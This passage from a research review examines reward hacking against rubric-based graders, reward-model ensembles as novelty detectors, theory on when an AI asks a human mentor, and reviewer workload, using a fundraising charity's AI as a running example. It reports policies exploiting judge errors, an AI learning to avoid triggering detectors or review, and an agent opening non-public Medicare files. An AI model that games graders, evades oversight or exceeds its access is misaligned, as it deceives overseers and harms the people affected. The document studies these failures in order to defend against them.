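The poor result for OnlineRubrics contrasts with the gains Rezaei and colleagues reported. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 37.7 percent on HealthBench with OnlineRubrics, 38.3 percent with fixed rubrics, and 42.3 percent with EvoRubrics. Adding criteria during training therefore doesn't reliably beat a fixed rubric. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

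The last row is the most relevant to human rulings. When the rubric writer had no human-made rubric to imitate, it still helped the policy on medical cases, but the policy became much worse than the original model at following general instructions. Fixed human-made rubrics led to a similar loss. Only the full version of EvoRubrics, which rewarded its rubric writer for staying close to the human-made rubrics, did better than the original model on both tests.

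These are also task scores, and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the answers in both training and evaluation. A policy that had learned to exploit this judge's errors in training could keep its advantage in evaluation. Ding and colleagues warn that a policy and rubric writer built from the same model may reinforce each other's biases.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces RACE, a method that revises the rubric only when it stops distinguishing between answers, rather than at every step. The researchers first trained a model that alternated between answering and writing rubrics on a fixed schedule. By step 1,000, all the answers had the same score in 44 percent of groups, compared with 27 to 32 percent at earlier checks.

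When a group of answers gets nearly equal scores, RACE checks whether the answers themselves are nearly the same. If they are, it skips the group. If they differ, it attributes the close scores to the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When enough groups have scores that are both high and nearly equal, training switches from the policy to the rubric writer, and it switches back when the rubrics stop improving. The same model serves as both policy and rubric writer, while a separate judge stays fixed.

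The rubric writer earns its reward for widening the gap between the two stored answers. If *m* is the gap under the new rubric and *m*₀ the gap under the old one, the reward is

*m* / max(|*m*₀|, 0.05), limited to the range from −1 to 1.

Suppose the old rubric scored a letter with a misleading deadline at 0.52 and an honest one at 0.50. A new rubric earns 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 if it puts the misleading letter ahead by 0.04, and −0.8 if it puts the honest letter ahead by the same amount. The method therefore strengthens the old rubric's preferences, whether or not they were right. If the old rubric scored the letters equally, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides which counts as better.

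Chen and colleagues compared RACE with methods that alternate on a fixed schedule. RACE had the best average score and beat the strongest of these methods on all eight tasks, which covered areas such as mathematics, code and following instructions. The comparison doesn't measure reward hacking. The old preferences may usually be right on tasks like these, but they are likely to be wrong about a charity's most profitable letters.

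### Simulating exploits in advance

Yang, Zhang and colleagues objected in *Rubric Armor* (October 2026) that existing methods refine criteria using whatever answers are available, not answers that deliberately exploit the rubric. Comparing a policy's answers can't reveal a trick the policy hasn't tried yet.

The objection is weaker against OnlineRubrics than it first seems, because a policy in training does search for exploits, and the new criteria apply before the policy learns from its current answers. But o3-mini has to detect the exploit among ordinary differences in wording and content. If the AI is already sending letters to donors, a criterion based on its behavior is added only after the harm has occurred.

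Their remedy, RubricArmor, attacks and repairs each rubric before training begins.

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should get full marks despite a serious defect, and names the defect.
2. A judge grades the answer. If it gets full marks, another model checks that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision if the answer now loses marks and a reviewing model confirms that the other valid criteria remain.
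4. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds, or until several rounds pass without an accepted revision.

In one example, the rubric for a question about France's capital checked only that the answer was Paris. An answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks, so the repaired rubric also had a criterion for the city's location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better answer 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for the best competing method and 70.1 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The improvement depended on writing answers that exploited the rubric. Accuracy fell to 71.7 percent when the method looked for weaknesses without writing an answer, and to 72.8 percent when it wrote answers without trying to exploit the rubric.

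The story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues showed that accuracy on existing pairs is weak evidence about what happens under optimization. The RubricArmor researchers also trained three policies against the rubrics, and RubricArmor led to the best benchmark results in 13 of 15 settings. That is stronger evidence, but it doesn't measure reward hacking directly. One model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was used as the attacker, the repairer and both checkers, so a defect it fails to detect would get through every stage.

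### Human rulings and model-written criteria

Models wrote most of these revisions because people could not have kept up. OnlineRubrics made three passes over 1,500 everyday prompts and produced about eight criteria per prompt each time, or roughly 36,000 in all. At one minute per criterion, a reviewer would need 600 hours.

In these methods, as in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, another model recognizes the exploits and rules against them, whereas the defenders' reply depends on a person doing so. That model's standard for what counts as a fault is itself a learned proxy. The results support the claim that revising the criteria can keep training useful for longer. They are weaker evidence that the criteria stay close to what people want, especially where a method rewards criteria only for telling answers apart.

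In Fan and Yoon's *MetaRubric*, a model may clarify the wording of a criterion but not change what it requires. For example, "considers the patient's location" can become "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts a revision only if it improves agreement with a separate set of reference judgments and passes a check on its meaning. The full method raised accuracy on a set of medical research questions by 6.0 to 20.4 points over training with a fixed judge. But it also changed the scoring and the training prompts, so the rule about revisions may have contributed only a little to this gain.

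In the charity's case, the reviewer would decide what is forbidden and a model would make the wording precise. These two tasks are hard to separate in borderline cases. If a model rewords "gives a false deadline" as "makes readers believe they must act sooner than they need to", the criterion now covers the matching offer that the donor renews every Monday. The reviewer may have meant to forbid that offer, or the model may have added a prohibition that only she should make.

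She could settle such cases without judging abstract criteria. Each new criterion in OnlineRubrics comes from a pair of answers, so the charity could show her the two letters and ask which are acceptable. It could do the same with simulated exploits, which no donor receives. When an attacker plants a defect, its output can also include a description of the defect, which would alert her to faults she can't see in the letter, such as the families missing from the housing figures.

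## Whether the system asks in time

When a ruling follows a complaint, as with the misleading success story, the letter has already gone out. To get a ruling before a letter goes out, the AI has to pick out the doubtful letters itself. A *novelty detector* is the part of a system that decides whether a case is unfamiliar enough to send to a human.

### Disagreement as a sign of novelty

One way to build a novelty detector is to train several models on the same rulings and look for cases where their verdicts differ. The models start from different random settings, so they may learn different rules. If one learns "no false statements" and another learns "no misleading impressions", their disagreement about the one client in 400 shows that the rulings don't settle that case.

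Suppose five models score each letter from 0 to 1, and the AI may send any letter with an average score of at least 0.5. If the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, is above 0.01, the AI asks the reviewer before sending the letter.

| Letter | Scores | Average | Lowest | Variance | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True story, told with consent | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.8 | 0.002 | Sends it |
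| One client in 400 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.2 | 0.094 | Asks |
| Housing letter | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.002 | Sends it |

If it went by the average alone, the AI would send all three. The detector stops the success story but not the housing letter, which leaves out the families the charity couldn't reach. The reviewer always approves that letter, so all five models have learned her mistake, and adding more models trained on her rulings wouldn't help.

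Five models are also a small sample of the rules that training might produce. If one in ten of those rules would forbid a particular letter, the chance that five independently trained models all permit it is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. With 20 models it is still 12 percent.

### What the ensemble studies found

An *ensemble* is a group of models used together. Two studies from 2023 tested ensembles of reward models under optimization. Both combined the models' scores into a single cautious score and didn't send any cases to a human. They therefore provide evidence on whether disagreement between models marks errors, but only indirect evidence on whether a system would ask people the right questions.

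Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical comparisons and varied only the random seed. They optimized a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against these models and used a reward model with 7 billion as the gold standard. In some runs they deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons, because human judges often disagree about that much. They tried the average of the five scores and two more cautious scores. One was the lowest of the five. The other was

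average − *λ* × variance,

where *λ* sets the penalty for disagreement.

When the policy picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious score led to over-optimization, but the plain average did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced over-optimization but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced answer quality.

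In the runs with wrong labels, disagreement among the reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their average score, but only about 20 percent when the score included the variance penalty. This is the most useful result for a novelty detector, because it suggests that a search exploiting one model's errors moves toward answers on which the others disagree. Coste and colleagues kept the reward models frozen and left open whether ensembles help as much when new judgments keep arriving.

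Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined how much variety among the models matters. Developers first train a language model at length on general text, which is called pretraining, and then fine-tune it more briefly for a task. The researchers pretrained five models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which produced 25 reward models for each size and task.

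The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out examples. The largest ones correctly predicted people's preferences between assistant replies 69.2 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs chose differently more than half the time when each picked the best of 16 replies or summaries. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate each other's choices. Coste and colleagues had built their ensembles from models with the same pretraining, so those models probably agreed more than they should have.

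Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining did best, and both kinds of ensemble beat a single reward model. But neither eliminated reward hacking, because sometimes all the models in an ensemble made the same error. In one example, they all gave a good score to a long reply that didn't answer the request. Summaries became too short when the policy was trained for factual accuracy and too long when it was trained for general quality.

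Eisenstein and colleagues also had to deal with score differences that didn't reflect real disagreement. Comparisons determine only relative scores, so two models can rank every letter identically and still give scores 10 points apart. To address this, the researchers added a training term that pulls scores toward zero. Rulings have an advantage here because "allow" and "forbid" give every model the same scale.

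In the Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues wanted to use ensemble disagreement to choose which clips people should compare. They chose clips at random instead, because disagreement had done no better and had slowed updates of the reward model. This result is only weak evidence against using disagreement as an alarm, because it concerns which labels most improve a reward model, and a decision can be dangerous without being especially informative.

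Later research has tried to make ensembles more varied or reduce the computation they need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some ensembles that share one network and differ only in their final layers, and others that give each member its own small set of added weights. The second kind worked better against reward hacking, which fits what Eisenstein and colleagues found, since members that share more of their network have less room to differ. But a better policy at the end of training doesn't show that a detector would catch harmful decisions in time. A direct test would have to measure how many harmful decisions the detector sends to people while a policy is searching for ways past it.

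### Searching past the detector

The extension rule is a proxy for the reviewer's verdict on a letter, and the detector is a second proxy, for whether she needs to see the letter. An AI that maximizes donations can raise more money through errors in both. If it has to wait a day for each ruling, it also has a reason to prefer letters that don't trigger a review.

If the 10 wrongly permitted letters in the earlier example had the largest donation advantage considered there, a detector that caught nine of them would still leave a 45 percent chance of sending a misleading letter, down from 98 percent.

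Training can make this worse if the policy loses reward whenever the detector reacts, because the policy may learn to avoid triggering the detector without correcting the fault. The spot-check experiment described earlier gave an early sign of this.

Random checks are harder to avoid. The charity could send 1 percent of all letters to the reviewer, however familiar they look. If the AI repeats an exploit in 100 letters, the chance that she sees at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. With 500 letters, it is over 99 percent. Random checks therefore work well against exploits that do a little harm many times, but they would probably miss a single disastrous letter.

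### What asking can guarantee

In one branch of learning theory, researchers assume that the AI can tell when a case is unfamiliar, and they work out what asking can then achieve. Plaut and colleagues give each decision a payoff *μ*, the chance that it causes no catastrophe if none has happened yet. The chance of getting through *T* decisions safely is the product *μ*₁*μ*₂…*μ*_T. Even if every payoff is 0.999999, the chance of getting through a million decisions safely is only about 0.37.

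Before each decision, the AI can ask a mentor, who shows what she would do. The AI never sees the payoffs, because nobody observes the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. As the number of decisions *T* grows, the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the AI's should shrink to zero, and so should the share of decisions on which the AI asks.

Like the weighted majority method, the algorithm gives weights to many candidate policies. It sometimes asks at random, because her answers are its only feedback. It also asks whenever a case is farther than a distance *ε* from every stored answer that supports the action the algorithm is about to take.

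The halving bound limits only the number of mistakes. Asking the mentor about distant cases also limits how much risk each mistake adds, given an assumption called *local generalization*. Under this assumption, using the mentor's answer from case *x*′ in case *x* changes the risk by at most *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖, where ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between the cases and *L* is a constant. If the AI reuses answers only from cases within distance *ε*, each mistake adds at most *Lε* of risk, and *R* mistakes add at most *LεR*. With *L* = 1, *ε* = 0.0001 and ten mistakes, the added risk is at most 0.1 percent.

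*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an AI whose actions change the situations it meets later. A wrong action may trap it in a bad state forever. The paper proves that the AI's average reward still approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often.

The guarantee holds only relative to the mentor, so it doesn't protect against her mistakes. It also requires that her policy belong to a known class that a learner could learn in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is fatal, and that she answer before the AI acts.

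### Where the guarantee fails

Plaut and colleagues also proved a negative result for policies that aren't learnable in this sense. For example, every case could be a point on a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. A coin toss decides which action is safe in each section, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the next.

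Suppose an AI makes a million decisions spread evenly along this line but asks only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and will be wrong about half the time there, with each wrong decision carrying an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would never cause one. Asking once in every section would solve this particular problem. But for any AI that asks about a share of its decisions that shrinks to zero, the theorem shows that some version of the problem with finer sections makes catastrophe almost certain in the long run.

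Local generalization holds in that example, and the AI fails because the answers follow no pattern. Without local generalization, the guarantee fails even for some policies whose pattern is easy to learn from random examples. For the charity, whether local generalization holds depends on how the AI measures distance. A letter with a true deadline and a letter with a false one can have the same words. If the AI compares only the wording, the distance between them is zero, yet the reviewer allows one and forbids the other. The measure would have to include facts about the offer.

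Another difficulty is the number of questions, which in the 2025 paper grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a case. The table leaves out the constants in the formula.

| Dimensions | Questions in a million decisions | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10 | About 530,000 | 53% |
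| 100 | About 930,000 | 93% |

With ten dimensions, the share would fall to 1 percent only after 10⁴⁴ decisions. These worst-case bounds assume an AI that starts with no answers. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of data could improve the bounds significantly, and an existing precedent base would be such a set. They also acknowledge that their algorithm needs perfect distance measurements, which is like needing a perfect novelty detector, and that building one remains a major open problem.

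### A pessimistic agent

An agent can also be cautious without measuring how similar two cases are. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It selects the most likely models, adding more until together they cover more than a fraction *β* of the probability, then looks for the plan with the best worst case across those models. It asks its mentor for help when following her looks sufficiently better than its own plan, or when every plan has a worst case of zero reward.

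Let *E* be something that has never happened, such as sending a letter to a newly bereaved person. The true model of the world has a twin that makes the same predictions until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until *E* happens, no evidence can favor one over the other. If *β* is high enough to keep the twin under consideration, any plan that causes *E* has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks.

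Cohen and Hutter call the result the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem, where "precedent" means that something has never happened, not that a human has ruled on it. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − *β*)/(*c w*),

where *w* is the starting probability of the true model and *c* is the twin's probability relative to it. If *w* and *c* are both 1 in 1,000, keeping the chance of failure below 1 percent requires 1 − *β* to be less than 10⁻⁸.

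Nobody has to describe *E* in advance, or even recognize it when it happens. That would help with bereavement, which the charity had left off its list of factors. But every letter is unprecedented in some respect, and a given *β* protects only against events whose *c* is large enough. Raising *β* protects against more events but also makes the agent more reluctant to act alone.

The theorem assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers and that a program with limited resources could detect *E*. The mentor might also cause *E* herself when the agent asks. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking goes to zero, but they can't say how soon. The agent also takes far too much computation to run, except with very simple models of the world. Their result shows that an agent can be cautious about anything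 new and still learn to act well, but engineers still have to find a practical approximation.

### How many rulings people can supply

Even a good detector needs people to rule on the cases it flags. If an AI makes a million decisions a day and refers 1 percent of them, people must make 10,000 rulings a day. At five minutes each, that takes about 833 hours, or the work of about 104 reviewers on eight-hour days. Requiring three reviewers to agree on each case, as a safeguard against careless approvals, would triple the number of reviewers needed.

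If the reviewers can manage only 8,000 rulings a day, the queue grows by 2,000 a day. After 30 days it holds 60,000 cases, and a new one waits more than a week. An AI that acts only on settled cases would delay each letter until the ruling came. An AI that sends the letter when nobody answers within a day would send thousands of letters without review.

Most referrals would probably be false alarms. Suppose the system makes a million decisions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 90 of those but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. The reviewers would then see about 10,090 cases a day, of which one in 112 is harmful, and they may well start approving everything. A more sensitive detector that caught 99 harmful decisions but flagged 10 percent of the harmless ones would send them about 100,000 cases a day.

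Similar cases could share a ruling. If the 10,000 referrals fell into 500 groups, 500 rulings might settle them all. But somebody or something has to form the groups, and if the grouping is wrong, some cases will get a ruling that doesn't fit them.

### Harm before a correction

The detector will miss some harmful decisions, and the AI will keep making them until someone notices and corrects it. Let *m* be the number of decisions the AI makes before the correction, *e* the share that are harmful and go undetected, and *h* the average harm of each. The expected harm is *m* × *e* × *h*. The table assumes a million decisions a day and $50 of harm per error.

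| Undetected error rate | Days before correction | Harmful decisions | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10 | $500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 60 | 600 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 60,000 | $3 million |

Because the factors multiply, cutting the delay to a tenth helps as much as cutting the error rate to a tenth. Search makes delay more harmful, since an AI that has found a rewarding exploit will repeat it and raise *e* until somebody stops it.

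The charity could limit *m* directly by sending each new kind of letter to 100 donors and waiting a week before sending more. This would work only if the AI recognized new kinds of letters, which is the same task the detector performs, and if the harm showed within the week.

### Two records of delay

Meta keeps banks of images that break its rules, and its Media Matching Service can automatically remove posts that contain them. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that resembled the crest of the national police and showed officers beating someone with batons. Meta had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank, which led to its removal across the platform, including from this user's post. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, overturned the removal in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

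By then, 215 users had appealed against removals of the cartoon and 98 percent of them had won, according to a Board statement quoted in Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board*. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

The bank works much like a simple precedent base, with one stored decision that the system extends to matching images. A novelty detector would not have helped, because every new copy matched an image already in the bank. Meta already had human judgments that the stored decision was wrong, from about 211 successful appeals. Those appeals restored individual posts but did not correct the stored decision, which kept causing removals. A rule that suspended any stored decision after five successful appeals might have prevented many of the later removals.

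The Board recommended time limits for taking wrongly stored images out of the banks once Meta had marked them for another review. Meta's response, in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find patterns in mistaken removals.

Discovery can be slow as well. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US public health insurance program. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it in September. The incident shows that a developer can take a month or more to find out what its own agent has done, though it isn't evidence of how well precedents work, because no precedent system was involved. From June 30 to August 1, the shortest interval those dates allow, a system making a million decisions a day would make about 32 million. A charity that waited only a week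 after each trial batch would have sent the remaining letters long before it discovered a problem that took this long to surface.
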